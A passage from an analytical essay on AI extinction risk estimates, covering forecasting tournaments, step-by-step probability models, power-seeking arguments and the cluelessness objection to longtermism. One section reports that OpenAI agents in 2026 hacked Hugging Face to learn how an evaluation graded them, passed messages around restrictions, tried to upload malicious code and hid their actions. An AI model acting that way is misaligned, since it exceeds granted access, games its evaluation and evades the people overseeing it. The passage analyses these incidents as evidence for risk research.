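The largest attempt to get careful estimates was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. According to *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the institute wanted to compare specialists in the various dangers with "superforecasters", people who had made accurate short-term forecasts. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that about half of the 169 participants were superforecasters.

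The superforecasters and specialists first made forecasts alone, then joined separate groups. The organisers later merged each group of superforecasters with a group of specialists, and the two sides argued before everyone forecast again. The organisers offered money for persuading others as well as for accuracy. Participants typically spent dozens of hours on the exercise, according to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023). They made the last changes to their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

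They gave these answers about AI:

| Chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | Close to 0% | 0.38% | 1% |

Narayanan and Kapoor, who consider this the best exercise of its kind, observe that the experts' upper-quartile estimate is at least a hundred times the superforecasters' lower-quartile estimate. Few participants changed their minds. Narayanan and Kapoor also read the participants' explanations and found mostly the sort of speculation anyone might offer. One explanation was that AI might accidentally kill everyone by cooling the planet to make computers run faster. Another was that AI would look for resources in space and leave people alone.

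A hundredfold disagreement makes a precise estimate difficult, but it matters less for the utilitarian argument than it seems to. Greaves and MacAskill's cautious figure of 0.1% is only about a quarter of the superforecasters' median of 0.38%. With a world population of 8.3 billion, a 0.38% chance of extinction means about 31.5 million deaths in expectation. A reader who trusts only the superforecasters, the more sceptical group, and accepts their median still gets a large risk. Only the near-zero answers from some superforecasters could overturn the argument, and the tournament gives no reason to prefer those answers to the others.

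The institute later brought sceptical and worried forecasters together to find evidence that might settle their disagreement. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the two groups were about 20 percentage points apart on the chance of existential catastrophe, and that the best evidence they could think of would close the gap by only about one point. Their forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer. The sceptics gave a median probability of 30%, and the worried group 40%, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low self-reported wellbeing in that period. Much of their disagreement may therefore be about how soon such outcomes could happen.

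### How the forecasters have done since

By the time the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. Both the experts and the superforecasters had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. In July 2025 an AI system reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which the experts had given an 8.6% chance and the superforecasters 2.3%. Across that question and three others about benchmarks (standard tests of AI ability), the experts had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6% and the superforecasters 9.7%. These were hardly four separate failures, since a single misjudgement about how fast language models would improve could produce them all.

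The bias did not extend to technology in general. Both groups expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be much cheaper by 2024 than it was. They also overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air. The superforecasters' median forecast was 32 times the true figure, and the experts' was 60 times.

Over all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. Narayanan and Kapoor had written that anyone who trusted these numbers at all should trust the superforecasters, because earlier research found them better than specialists at integrating information. This result gives little support for that preference, and on the AI questions the experts did better. Members of the public did far worse than both groups. But individual forecasters were no more accurate than simple predictions that nothing would change or that the current trend would continue.

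The Forecasting Research Institute also found almost no link between accuracy on these questions and beliefs about extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect this, and it means we can't choose between 3% and 0.38% simply by trusting the more accurate forecasters. The group's median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, although it didn't clearly beat extrapolating past trends. But pooling forecasts removes only errors that point in different directions, so if all the forecasters share a bias about extinction, the median will have it too.

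Forecasters in other projects have underestimated AI as well. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes an experiment that Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, ran from 2021 to 2023. On a test of competition mathematics, AI systems scored at the far upper edge of what forecasters had thought possible. By the second year the machine-learning researchers had corrected their forecasts, while the superforecasters' forecasts were still too low. People can evidently learn to forecast AI when they see regular results, but no one will get such feedback about extinction.

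### What the surveys of 2026 measured

The institute now surveys a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. From 19 May to 10 June 2026 it asked them how likely AI was to kill more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the median expert's answers for two imagined futures, one in which AI is only a capable assistant by 2030 and another in which it can match or surpass the best people at mental and physical work.

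| Chance of an AI catastrophe killing over 10% of people | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The 10% is the probability of a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity and leaves more than seven billion survivors, so it is not a p(doom), though people may be tempted to read it as one. At today's population, a 10% chance of 830 million deaths and a 1% chance of extinction both amount to 83 million expected deaths. A total utilitarian would consider the extinction risk far worse, unless the survivors of the smaller catastrophe could never recover.

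Estimates are higher when catastrophe is defined more broadly. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median expert gave it 62%, the median superforecaster 70% and the public 35%, so superforecasters are not complacent about AI, whatever they think about extinction. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a survey in which MIT researchers asked 272 experts in late 2025 to rate 24 kinds of risk. The experts gave 18 of them a more than 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm if nothing changes. The survey counted any loss above $100 billion as catastrophic, as IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* explains. Americans reported nearly $21 billion of cybercrime losses to the FBI in 2025, so a harm could meet that definition without threatening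 humanity's survival.

The wording of a question can also mislead the organisers. *Introducing LEAP*, the institute's account of the panel's early results, described one set of answers as probabilities when panellists had actually predicted how the panel would later vote. The institute revised the report after readers pointed out the error.

A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay argued that p(doom) has no clear baseline. Astronomers can estimate the danger from asteroids by assuming that nobody will try to deflect one. AI exists only because people develop it, and companies try to make it controllable in the ordinary course of business, so there is no natural "if we do nothing" case. Suppose a forecaster thinks the chance of catastrophe is 10% if governments do nothing and 1% if they act, and is 90% sure that they will act. Her overall estimate is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 10%, or 1.9%. A minister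 who reads 1.9% as a reason to do nothing has misunderstood her. In the survey, some panellists gave low figures because they expected smaller disasters to frighten governments into acting before a tenth of humanity died. To judge a proposed law, a legislature needs separate estimates of the risk with and without it, and few forecasters publish them.

### Numbers for events that happen once

Some critics go further than Narayanan and Kapoor and say it makes no sense to assign a probability to something that can happen only once. The blogger Scott Alexander has argued against this, and Narayanan and Kapoor largely agree with him. Every election is unique, but one can still check whether events a forecaster calls 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. Narayanan and Kapoor object that nobody has yet produced a well-supported probability of human extinction from AI, but they accept that somebody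 might one day.

A common reply to skeptics of such estimates is that people who refuse to give a number still act on one. Suppose a legislature thinks that limits on open models would halve the chance of extinction but would do as much harm as 415,000 deaths, for instance by delaying new medicines. With 8.3 billion people alive, the limits do more good than harm in expectation if the chance of extinction without them is above 0.01%. If the legislature rejects the limits as too harmful, it is acting as though the chance were lower than that, even if no legislator has mentioned a probability.

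This works only if the legislature accepts the rest of the calculation. A member might vote no because she thinks the limits would be useless, or because she thinks the state has no right to impose them on such grounds. Her vote would then tell us nothing about her view of the risk. At most, a vote gives an upper or lower bound on the probability. Still, people who distrust these numbers find it hard to do without them. Lina Khan, then chair of the Federal Trade Commission, once called herself a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor used the remark to show how differently people understand the same figure, but added that 15% was about a thousand times too high for the label, which implies that their own cut-off for optimism is around 0.015%.

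Doubt about the method also counts against estimates near zero, because a person who puts the risk from AI at one in a million is claiming to know a great deal about how its development will go. Narayanan and Kapoor open their essay by asking whether anyone would believe them if they announced an 80% chance of aliens landing within ten years. Nobody would, both because there are no past landings to count and because we see no sign of any aliens on the way. With AI, several of the world's richest companies have announced that they are trying to build systems that surpass people at almost everything.

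Narayanan and Kapoor answer that high estimates carry a greater burden of proof because people cite them to justify restricting others' freedom. That may be a fair rule for politics, but it doesn't help a person decide what to believe. In *The AI race has a bigger risk than extinction*, a columnist for The Indian Express agrees that no empirical method can yield the probability, but thinks the case for keeping humans able to intervene doesn't depend on it.

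### Estimates built from steps

Instead of guessing the whole probability at once, a forecaster can divide the path to catastrophe into steps, estimate each and multiply. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith made the best-known attempt in 2021. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, sets out a later version of Carlsmith's steps, which concern the years up to 2070:

1. People become able to build powerful AI agents at an affordable cost.
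2. They have strong incentives to do so.
3. Aligned systems of this kind are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use.
4. Some of the misaligned systems seek power over people in ways that have a large impact.
5. The problem grows until humanity has lost all its power.
6. That loss is an existential catastrophe.

If each of the six steps has a 60% chance, the combined probability is 0.6⁶, or 4.7%. At 80% a step it is 26%, and at 40% it is 0.4%, close to the superforecasters' median. Two people can therefore differ by only a factor of two on each step and reach final estimates that differ by a factor of 64. The method still depends on personal judgement, but critics can see which judgements to dispute, and researchers can look for evidence on some of the steps.

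Multiplying works only if each probability is estimated on the assumption that the earlier steps have already happened, as Carlsmith's are. If two steps each have a 50% chance, but the second becomes 90% likely once the first has occurred, the chance of both is 45%, not the 25% that comes from multiplying 50% by 50%. Dividing one step into five also tends to lower the answer, because people rarely give any step a chance close to 100%. The product also covers only one route to catastrophe. A dictator who used an obedient AI system to make his rule permanent would bring about an existential catastrophe too, but Carlsmith's steps don't include that case. Carl Franzen argues in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* that people should worry less about extinction than about humans using AI to oppress and kill, a danger that may partly belong in p(doom).

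The psychologist Steven Pinker distrusts this way of reasoning. In remarks quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023), he complained that people who fear AI build a chain of abstract reasoning, "throwing in one dubious assumption after another". He is right that such chains feel more convincing than they should. But the probability of such a chain is low, not zero, and can be estimated by multiplying the probabilities of its steps. Six steps at 20% each give about 0.006%, which for 8.3 billion people is about 530,000 expected deaths.

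### Would AI systems seek power?

Thorstad concentrates on the third and fourth steps. Defenders of these steps usually appeal to "instrumental convergence", the idea that power helps with almost any goal, so agents with very different goals will all seek it. He thinks this conflates several claims. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. So the usefulness of power doesn't establish that AI agents will pursue it. Even if they do pursue some, the argument works only if they want so much power that humanity would permanently lose control, and very few humans have ever wanted that much.

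He also thinks misalignment alone is not enough for catastrophe, since a system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned but harmless. He accepts that training often goes wrong in small ways. In one experiment, an agent rewarded for seeing few dry tomatoes put a bucket over its head. In another, an agent that had learned to open chests with keys kept collecting keys and ignored the chests. But these were very simple systems, and he argues that language models understand far more about what people want. When he asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, whether it would give everyone tumours in order to cure cancer sooner, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

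That exchange is weak evidence, because a model that can state the right principle in conversation may not follow it when it is working on a long task and its score depends on the result. Thorstad's paper is dated June 2026. The following month, OpenAI's agents broke into another company during a test, although any of them could presumably have explained why hacking is wrong.

His distinctions still hold despite this objection, and they should lower the estimate of anyone who had treated power-seeking as nearly proved. Someone who began with 60% for every step and cut the third and fourth to 20% each would go from 4.7% to 0.5%. To go much lower, she would need a positive reason to think that AI agents won't seek power, but Thorstad aims only to show that the leading arguments fail to establish that they will.

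Pinker most recently disputed the first step in an open letter to Alexander in the autumn of 2026. He objected that people who expect superintelligence treat intelligence as a single quantity that can keep rising from animals to humans to machines. He sees any intelligent system as a mechanism that is good at some problems and bad at others, and that can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. Alexander answered that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in any ordinary sense, and that his argument depends on nothing more philosophical than that. He compared Pinker's objection to a joke paper that "proved" machines can never be bigger than humans because size has many dimensions, even though a cruise ship is bigger than a person. He also cited research in which a single factor accounted for about 80% of the differences in AI models' scores on tests from grammar to software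 engineering.

Alexander also reminded Pinker of his earlier doubts about AI progress. In 2022 Pinker had doubted that larger models would overcome the failures of GPT-3, which couldn't reliably say how many trophies are on a table after someone adds one to two. GPT-4 could answer that question. In 2023 Pinker wrote that he doubted progress would be exponential. Alexander concludes that improvement will stop somewhere, but that nobody has a good argument that it will stop just short of human ability.

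Alexander makes the stronger argument here, and the forecasting record supports him. But he has defended only one of the six steps. Pinker's remark about observation and experiment also matters more for the later steps, because a system that must run slow experiments to learn how to defeat its opponents gives them time to notice.

### Faster progress and disobedient agents

AI has repeatedly progressed faster than the median expert predicted. In late 2025, the median expert on the institute's panel predicted that the best score on a set of very hard programming problems would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, and the institute concluded that the median expert was "substantially underestimating" progress. A reader replied that the test had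 only 15 problems and that earlier models had together solved three, so GPT-5.2, with five, had added only two to the total.

METR, which evaluates AI models, estimates the longest software task, measured in hours of a human expert's time, that a model can complete at least 80% of the time. In the spring of 2026 the best figure was 1.5 hours, and the median expert surveyed expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that METR credited a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model with 3 hours and 6 minutes on 8 May, before the survey had closed. The same experts' median date for artificial general intelligence (AGI) was still 2050, assuming it arrives this century. The survey defined AGI as AI that outperforms highly skilled professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation.

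Suppose someone shares the median expert's forecasts of catastrophe by 2100, which are 2% if AI progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid, and for simplicity ignores anything in between. If she had thought rapid progress 20% likely, her overall estimate was 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 2%, or 3.6%. If recent results convince her that it is 50% likely, her estimate rises to 6%. The increase is real, but small compared with the hundredfold disagreements of 2022. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept all these results and change their minds very little, because they have always said that test scores are a poor guide to what AI does in the world.

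The incidents of 2026 are harder to dismiss because they happened outside the test. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, describe how hundreds of OpenAI's agents got onto the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how an evaluation was grading them. Other agents exchanged messages on an old wiki despite restrictions, or attacked a public software library and tried to upload malicious code. Kapoor and Narayanan place their view between those of cybersecurity specialists and AI safety researchers, who mostly see a crisis of alignment that will get worse as agents learn to reason covertly. In the Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, two long-standing critics of environmental alarm find little evidence that the agents acted of their own volition, but they still worry because software can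 do terrible damage without being autonomous.

Whether the agents had volition hardly matters for Carlsmith's fourth step. They gained access that nobody had given them because it helped with a task, and they hid what they were doing. This is small-scale instrumental convergence in systems that a leading company had trained and was trying to confine. It is good evidence that such behaviour can arise in capable models, a worry that critics could once dismiss as being about toy agents with keys and buckets. But the agents seem to have been trying to find out how their work was being marked. Nothing about the incident suggests that they sought lasting power over people, or that they could have kept it.

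Bayes' rule can be used to work out how far the incident should change someone's estimate. The prior odds are multiplied by how much likelier the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Suppose a person gives AI catastrophe a 1% chance, or odds of 1 to 99, and thinks incidents like these are twice as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that isn't. Her odds become 2 to 99, or about 2%. A person who weighs the evidence the same way but started at one in a million goes to about two in a million. A third, who expected careless companies to have such accidents whether or not catastrophe was coming, should barely change her estimate. All three can be reasoning correctly, and they will disagree about as much after the incident as they did before it.

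Evidence about the later steps would be more informative. If agents successfully resisted a determined attempt to shut them down for weeks, even people who expect accidents would have to revise their figures sharply. Years in which companies ran far more capable agents without serious breaches should lower the worried group's figures. The tournament's next questions resolve in 2030, and one is whether Bostrom will say by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

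## Whether anyone can tell which actions help the far future

In 2000 the philosopher James Lenman objected that consequentialism requires people to judge their acts by effects they mostly cannot foresee. If he is right, the utilitarian argument's fourth premise, that people can lower the chance of an AI catastrophe by acting now, is hard to defend.

In *Maximal cluelessness*, Mogensen (2019) illustrates the problem with a story from Passau, Germany. The priest Max Tremmel said that Johann Kühberger, his predecessor as the cathedral's director of music, had as a boy saved the young Adolf Hitler from drowning in the Danube. If the story is true, a plainly good deed helped cause millions of deaths, which nobody could have foreseen at the time.

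Less dramatic acts also have enormous unseen effects, because they change who will exist. In *Cluelessness*, Greaves imagines someone who stops on the way home to help an old woman across the road. Both of them then delay other people by a few seconds. Some of those people will conceive a child that day, and a delay of seconds changes which sperm fertilises the egg, so they have a different child. Everything that child and its descendants do is an effect of helping the woman. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman, “Consequentialism and Cluelessness”*, the effects anyone can foresee are a tiny fraction of the total.

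Greaves rejects some philosophers' hope that an act's distant effects die away, or that the good and bad ones cancel out. The number of people whose existence depends on the act grows with each generation, and random effects seldom cancel completely. If an act has 10,000 independent effects, each equally likely to add or subtract one unit of value, the total will typically be about 80 units from zero. With a million such effects, it will typically be about 800 units from zero.

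### Simple and complex cluelessness

Greaves nevertheless thinks Lenman's objection fails in cases like this. Helping the old woman might lead to an extra murderous dictator in the 22nd century, but so might walking past her, through an exactly parallel chain of accidents. Nobody has any reason to think one chain is more likely than the other, so the two possibilities should get equal credence and cancel out in the expected value, even though one of them may really happen. That leaves the foreseeable benefit of getting her safely across the road. Greaves calls this kind of uncertainty simple cluelessness and considers it harmless.

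Greaves's answer relies on the principle of indifference, a contested rule under which people should give possibilities equal credence when they have no more evidence for one than for another. Suppose you know only that a friend will take a book from a shelf and that each cover is a single colour. The rule gives red a 50% chance if the possibilities are "red" and "not red", but 10% if they are red and nine other colours. Many philosophers reject the principle because of such contradictions. Greaves replies that some restricted version must be right, since medical researchers rely on one whenever they analyse a trial without favouring a result in advance. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that her distinction between simple and complex cases fails and that cluelessness is a worse problem than she believes.

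Complex cluelessness arises when there are some reasons to think that one act will tend to have much better unforeseen effects than another, some reasons to think the opposite, and it is unclear how to weigh them against each other. Greaves gives the example of malaria nets. Saving children's lives affects the size of the population, and there are serious arguments both that the world has too many people and that it has too few. Foreign charities that pay for health care may also weaken the pressure on governments to provide it. These considerations differ too much in kind to cancel out by symmetry, and inconclusive arguments on both sides don't establish that each side is exactly 50% likely to be right.

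### A donation to an AI company

Suppose a donor is considering giving $1 billion to a new AI company whose founders care about safety. The company might develop methods that its rivals copy, and show legislators that careful testing is affordable. It might also push those rivals to release their models sooner, and its own researchers might find ways to make AI more powerful. The donors who backed OpenAI and Anthropic faced roughly this choice, and people still disagree about whether they made the world safer. The case meets all three of Greaves's conditions.

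For simplicity, assume that the money will change the chance of human extinction by one in 100,000, the reduction that Greaves and MacAskill expected from $1 billion of carefully targeted spending. The donor doesn't know whether the chance will rise or fall. With 8.3 billion people alive, a change of that size amounts to 83,000 lives in expectation. If *p* is the probability that the donation lowers the risk, its expected value is:

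EV = *p* × 83,000 − (1 − *p*) × 83,000

The donor thinks her evidence supports any value of *p* from 40% to 60%:

- At 40%, the expected value is 33,200 − 49,800, a loss of 16,600 lives.
- At 60%, it is 49,800 − 33,200, a gain of 16,600 lives.

Her credence is imprecise, so she has no reason to prefer either end of the range or the midpoint, where the expected value is zero. She therefore can't say whether the donation does more good than harm in expectation.

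This doesn't make giving and not giving equally good. If they were, a small improvement to one would decide the choice. A hungry donkey halfway between two identical bales of hay can pick either, and an extra mouthful in one bale would be enough reason to choose it. But if the AI company also promised to save 1,000 lives for certain, the donor's range would become a loss of 15,600 to a gain of 17,600, and she still wouldn't know what to do. Greaves thinks any theory of complex cluelessness has to explain why people find such choices so much more uncomfortable than the donkey's. The explanation she finds most promising is that there is sometimes no fact about whether an act is permissible, although the person still has to choose whether to do it.

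The size of the future doesn't settle the question either. If the future holds 10¹⁴ lives, the donation's expected value ranges from a loss of 200 million lives to a gain of 200 million. A larger future multiplied AI safety's advantage in the comparison with malaria nets, but here it multiplies the possible harm as much as the possible benefit.

Unequal stakes can settle whether the donation has a positive expected value. The expected value is positive at every probability in the donor's range if the possible benefit is more than one and a half times the possible harm, and negative at every probability in that range if the harm is more than one and a half times the benefit. The donor remains clueless only between these limits, although her estimates of the stakes may be as vague as her estimate of *p*.

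She could also look for more evidence before giving. If she could find out for certain whether the company would lower the risk, and gave only if it would, the expected gain would be *p* × 83,000, or between 33,200 and 49,800 lives. No real study would give her that certainty, and the company might raise the money elsewhere while she waited. But research into how past donations affected competition between AI companies could be worth far more to her than deciding immediately.

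### Malaria nets and Batman's sidekick

Mogensen argues that complex cluelessness undermines even effective altruists' favourite comparisons, such as the one that seems to show that anyone who wants to do the most good should give to the Against Malaria Foundation rather than the Make-A-Wish Foundation. Make-A-Wish spends about $7,500 on average to grant a wish to a seriously ill child. In 2013 it arranged for one such child, Miles Scott, to spend a day in San Francisco as Batman's sidekick, which cost the city around $105,000, covered by two philanthropists. The Against Malaria Foundation could save a child's life for about $4,500.

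Mogensen sets out four steps to the opposite conclusion:

1. Nearly all of the difference in value between the two donations comes from their effects over thousands or millions of years.
2. The evidence about those effects is too weak to justify precise probabilities.
3. Someone with a range of probabilities must prefer one option only if it has the higher expected value on every probability in the range. Decision theorists call this the maximality rule.
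4. At least one reasonable set of probabilities gives Make-A-Wish the higher expected value.

So a donor need not prefer the nets. She need not prefer Make-A-Wish either, and Mogensen doesn't recommend it.

He supports the fourth step with conflicting research on population. Some studies find that when fewer children die, parents have fewer babies, which offsets the lives saved. Others find that births fall by less than deaths do, so the population grows. Growth puts pressure on wildlife and resources, but larger populations seem to produce more inventions. Either effect might slightly change the risk of human extinction. Because the future is so large, a change of one billionth of one billionth of a percentage point in that risk could matter more than everything else in the comparison.

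The argument also applies to spending on AI risk. Mogensen writes that there is no good evidence that projects aimed at the far future achieve their goals. Nobody can observe results over such a long period, and people's intuitions about which projects work have a poor record where researchers can check them. He therefore doubts that someone who follows the maximality rule has to support such projects.

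Even if a donor is clueless about funding an AI company, she does not seem to be clueless about everything that might reduce AI risk. Researchers can find out within months whether a new test detects AI systems that deceive their developers, even though they cannot observe the test's effects in the year 3000. If the donor thinks research on such tests is 65% to 90% likely to lower the risk, again with equal stakes, its expected value is positive across her whole range. Better tests might give companies the confidence to build more dangerous systems, which is a reason to widen the range, but she becomes clueless only if it extends below 50%.

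Mogensen admits he can't prove his fourth step, since philosophers have no agreed method for deriving a range of probabilities from evidence. He relies largely on the intuition that the evidence is very ambiguous. He also says he is inclined to accept the usual effective altruist priorities, but doesn't know how to defend them with a theory that takes both the far future and our ignorance seriously.

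### Would a single probability help?

One way to avoid the problem is to insist on precise credences. On the orthodox view, a rational person assigns a single probability to each possibility. If the donor thinks the company has a 52% chance of lowering the risk, her expected gain is 3,320 lives and she should give.

The philosopher Adam Elga uses two bets to argue that credences should be precise. Suppose you think the probability of rain tomorrow lies between 30% and 70%. The first bet pays $15 if it stays dry and costs you $10 if it rains. The second pays $15 if it rains and costs you $10 if it stays dry. Each has an expected value between a loss of $2.50 and a gain of $7.50, so the maximality rule lets you refuse the first and then the second. But taking both would have gained you $5 whatever the weather. Someone with a precise credence, who judges each bet by its expected value, would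 never refuse both.

Mogensen accepts this as a drawback of the maximality rule but finds others in its rivals. Elga's case also seems to show that people should consider their choices together, which a person with imprecise credences can do. A donor might combine a gift to the AI company with support for an inspectorate that stops companies from cutting back on tests. The combination could have a positive expected value across her whole range of credences even if the gift alone did not.

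A precise probability also helps less than it seems to. If the donor puts the probability at 48% instead of 52%, the gain of 3,320 lives becomes a loss of the same size. Her calculation gives her an answer, but she can't justify the probability it depends on, and another donor with the same evidence might reasonably choose 48%. In *Simplifying cluelessness*, Trammell (2019) offers a way to model cluelessness without imprecise credences, and maintains that ordinary decision theory can't handle the problem. If he is right, rejecting imprecise credences won't make the problem disappear.

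### How quickly effects fade

In another version of Lenman's objection, people know which act is better, but its effects don't last. In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, Tarsney built two mathematical models to find out how long the effects would need to last. He assumed total utilitarianism, expected value and precise probabilities.

Tarsney compared two ways of spending $1 million. A public health programme in poor countries would save about 333 lives, which he counted as 10,000 years of healthy life. A project to reduce existential risk, such as research on new pathogens, would slightly raise the chance that humanity survives the next thousand years. He assumed that if humanity devoted all its labour to survival throughout that time, it could raise the chance by at least one percentage point. A million dollars buys about 20,000 of the 10¹⁶ hours that people will work in those thousand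 years. Its share of the one percentage point is 2 × 10⁻¹⁴, or two in a hundred trillion. He chose this estimate to be unfavourable to longtermism.

The benefit lasts until some event makes it irrelevant. A later catastrophe might destroy humanity anyway. Or, if humanity died out early, another intelligent species might evolve to take its place, so our survival would no longer make a difference. If such events happen at a rate of *r* a year, the chance that none has happened after *t* years is e^(−*rt*), and the project's benefits shrink in proportion. At a rate of one in 1,000 a year, the effect lasts a thousand years on average.

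In the simpler of Tarsney's two models, people stay on Earth and live about six billion healthy years each year. Multiplying that by 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ gives 0.00012 healthy years in expectation for every year that the effect lasts. To match the health programme's 10,000 healthy years, the effect would have to last about 83 million years on average. In the other model, people begin to settle other stars in 3022, travelling at a tenth of the speed of light, and each star supports 300 million people. The table gives the value of the $1 million project as a multiple of the value of the health programme:

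| Yearly rate of events that cancel the effect | People stay on Earth | People settle the stars |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.000012 | 0.0003 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.00012 | 3.3 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.0012 | 33,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.012 | 47 million |

If people stay on Earth, the health programme is better at every rate in the table. If they settle the stars, the project is better when cancelling events happen less often than about once every 7,400 years, or a 1.3% chance per century. Thorstad later disputed this threshold.

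A less cautious estimate of what the project achieves changes the result even if people never settle the stars. The Solar System might come to support a hundred times as much wellbeing as Earth does today, an increase Tarsney considers easy to achieve. If it did, and $1 million raised the chance of survival by one in ten billion, the project would be better at any annual rate below 0.6%.

Tarsney doesn't think anyone should rely on a single rate or model. Suppose there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that people will settle the stars and, if they do, a one-in-a-thousand chance that the yearly rate is one in a million or lower. The project is then worth at least 47 times as much as the health programme, and nearly all of that value comes from the one-in-a-million chance that both are true. He concludes that longtermism survives the problem of fading effects if people are willing to let such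 small probabilities decide the matter, and he has reservations about doing so.

His models also support a common reply to Lenman, that preventing extinction has unusually lasting and predictable effects. A country that reforms its constitution may reverse the reform a century later, or might have adopted it eventually without any campaign. Extinction is permanent, and survivors would probably have descendants, so we can expect preventing it to make a lasting difference without forecasting politics in the year 3000. For this reason Tarsney thinks that reducing existential risk may have more expected value than reforming institutions or changing social values. This is a good answer to the claim that nothing we do today will have lasting effects, but it leaves open whether the descendants' lives will be good.

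Tarsney's analysis doesn't help the donor who can't tell whether the AI company's project is more likely to help than to harm, because Tarsney assumes she has already made that judgment. If her $1 million lowered the chance of survival by 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ instead of raising it, the project would do 47 times as much harm as the health programme would do good, and the harm would be greater the longer the effect lasted.

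### Possibilities nobody has thought of

The donor at least knew which outcomes she was uncertain about, namely copied safety methods and a faster race. Decision theorists call it "unawareness" when a person hasn't thought of some possible outcomes. Tarsney remarks that a hundred years ago people could hardly have imagined most of today's leading existential risks. An official deciding in 1926 whether to fund a biology department could not have listed an engineered virus among the possible results, so she could not have given it a probability.

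Unimagined good and bad effects may not balance, as they would in a case of simple cluelessness, because people don't think of possibilities at random. A donor who learns about a company from its founders will hear more about how it might help than about how it might do harm. The effects she misses may therefore be mostly bad, or mostly good if she learns about the company from its critics instead. She may know that her list of possible effects is biased but not by how much. The researcher Anthony DiGiovanni has argued since 2025 that problems of this kind leave impartial altruists, who care equally about everyone who will ever live, without guidance about what to do.

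*Bracketing Cluelessness* (Kollin, Clifton, DiGiovanni and colleagues, 2025) tries to recover some guidance from the common-sense idea that someone who is clueless about some of an act's consequences should set those aside and decide on the rest. The paper calls this "bracketing" and offers two versions. *Bottom-Up Bracketing* (2026), an essay competition entry selected for publication and written under the pseudonym Impartial Partially, explains the difference. Bottom-up bracketing sets aside each person for whom it is unclear which option is better, then adds up the effects on everyone else. Top-down bracketing looks for the largest groups of people for whom, taken together, one option is clearly better.

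The bottom-up and top-down methods can disagree. Suppose an outbreak will hit one of two villages, and nobody has any idea which. A vaccine would do three units of good in the village with the outbreak and one unit of harm, through side effects, in the other. For either village alone, the expected result could be anything from a loss of one to a gain of three, so the bottom-up method sets aside both villages and gives no recommendation. The top-down method considers the villages together and favours the vaccine, because the total is a gain of two wherever the outbreak hits. That counts in favour of the top-down method. But the answers for different groups of people can also be opposite. A law that will certainly save two lives now and cause between one and three deaths later is clearly good for people today and clearly bad for people later, and its total effect is unclear.

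Bracketing could justify giving to global health instead of AI safety. Suppose a donor can spend $100 on malaria nets or give it to the AI company. At about $4.50 a net and $4,000 per life saved, roughly one net in 900 saves a life. On the earlier assumptions, giving the $100 to the company changes each living person's chance of dying in an AI catastrophe by only one in a trillion, up or down. Buying the nets clearly benefits the children who would get them. The effect on everyone else alive is unclear, so the bottom-up method leaves them out. If people in the distant future are also left out, the donor should buy the nets.

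A commenter on an online account of *Bracketing Cluelessness* objected that this won't work against most longtermists, who think AI may soon kill many of the people who receive nets. Whether the commenter is right depends on the project. If a donation to AI safety clearly lowers the risk, it clearly benefits everyone alive, so all 8.3 billion of them stay in the calculation. On the earlier figures for people alive today, the donation would then do more good than the nets if the chance of catastrophe is 5%, but less if it is 0.1%. The objection fails for a project that might raise the risk, such as the AI company.

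Future people also may not drop out of the comparison. Suppose Alice will exist, and have a happy life, only if a donor gives to one charity rather than another. If never existing counts as zero wellbeing, the first charity is better for Alice, and the bottom-up method has to include her. The second charity would have its own possible beneficiaries, and with enormous numbers of such people on both sides, the donor is as clueless as before. A person-affecting view would avoid this by denying that anyone benefits from coming into existence, but it would also require rejecting the total utilitarian's first premise.

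### Do the critics know any better?

Defenders of AI safety often reply that if cluelessness is a problem, it is a problem for everyone. Greaves observes that her three conditions also hold when a government decides whether to go to war or raise taxes for schools, and when a person chooses a job or considers having children. Most people make such decisions without certainty, and she thinks it close to pathological to be paralysed by every inconclusive argument. Perhaps effective altruists should be calmer about their choices too. She also suggests that her conditions may not capture what troubles people about charity.

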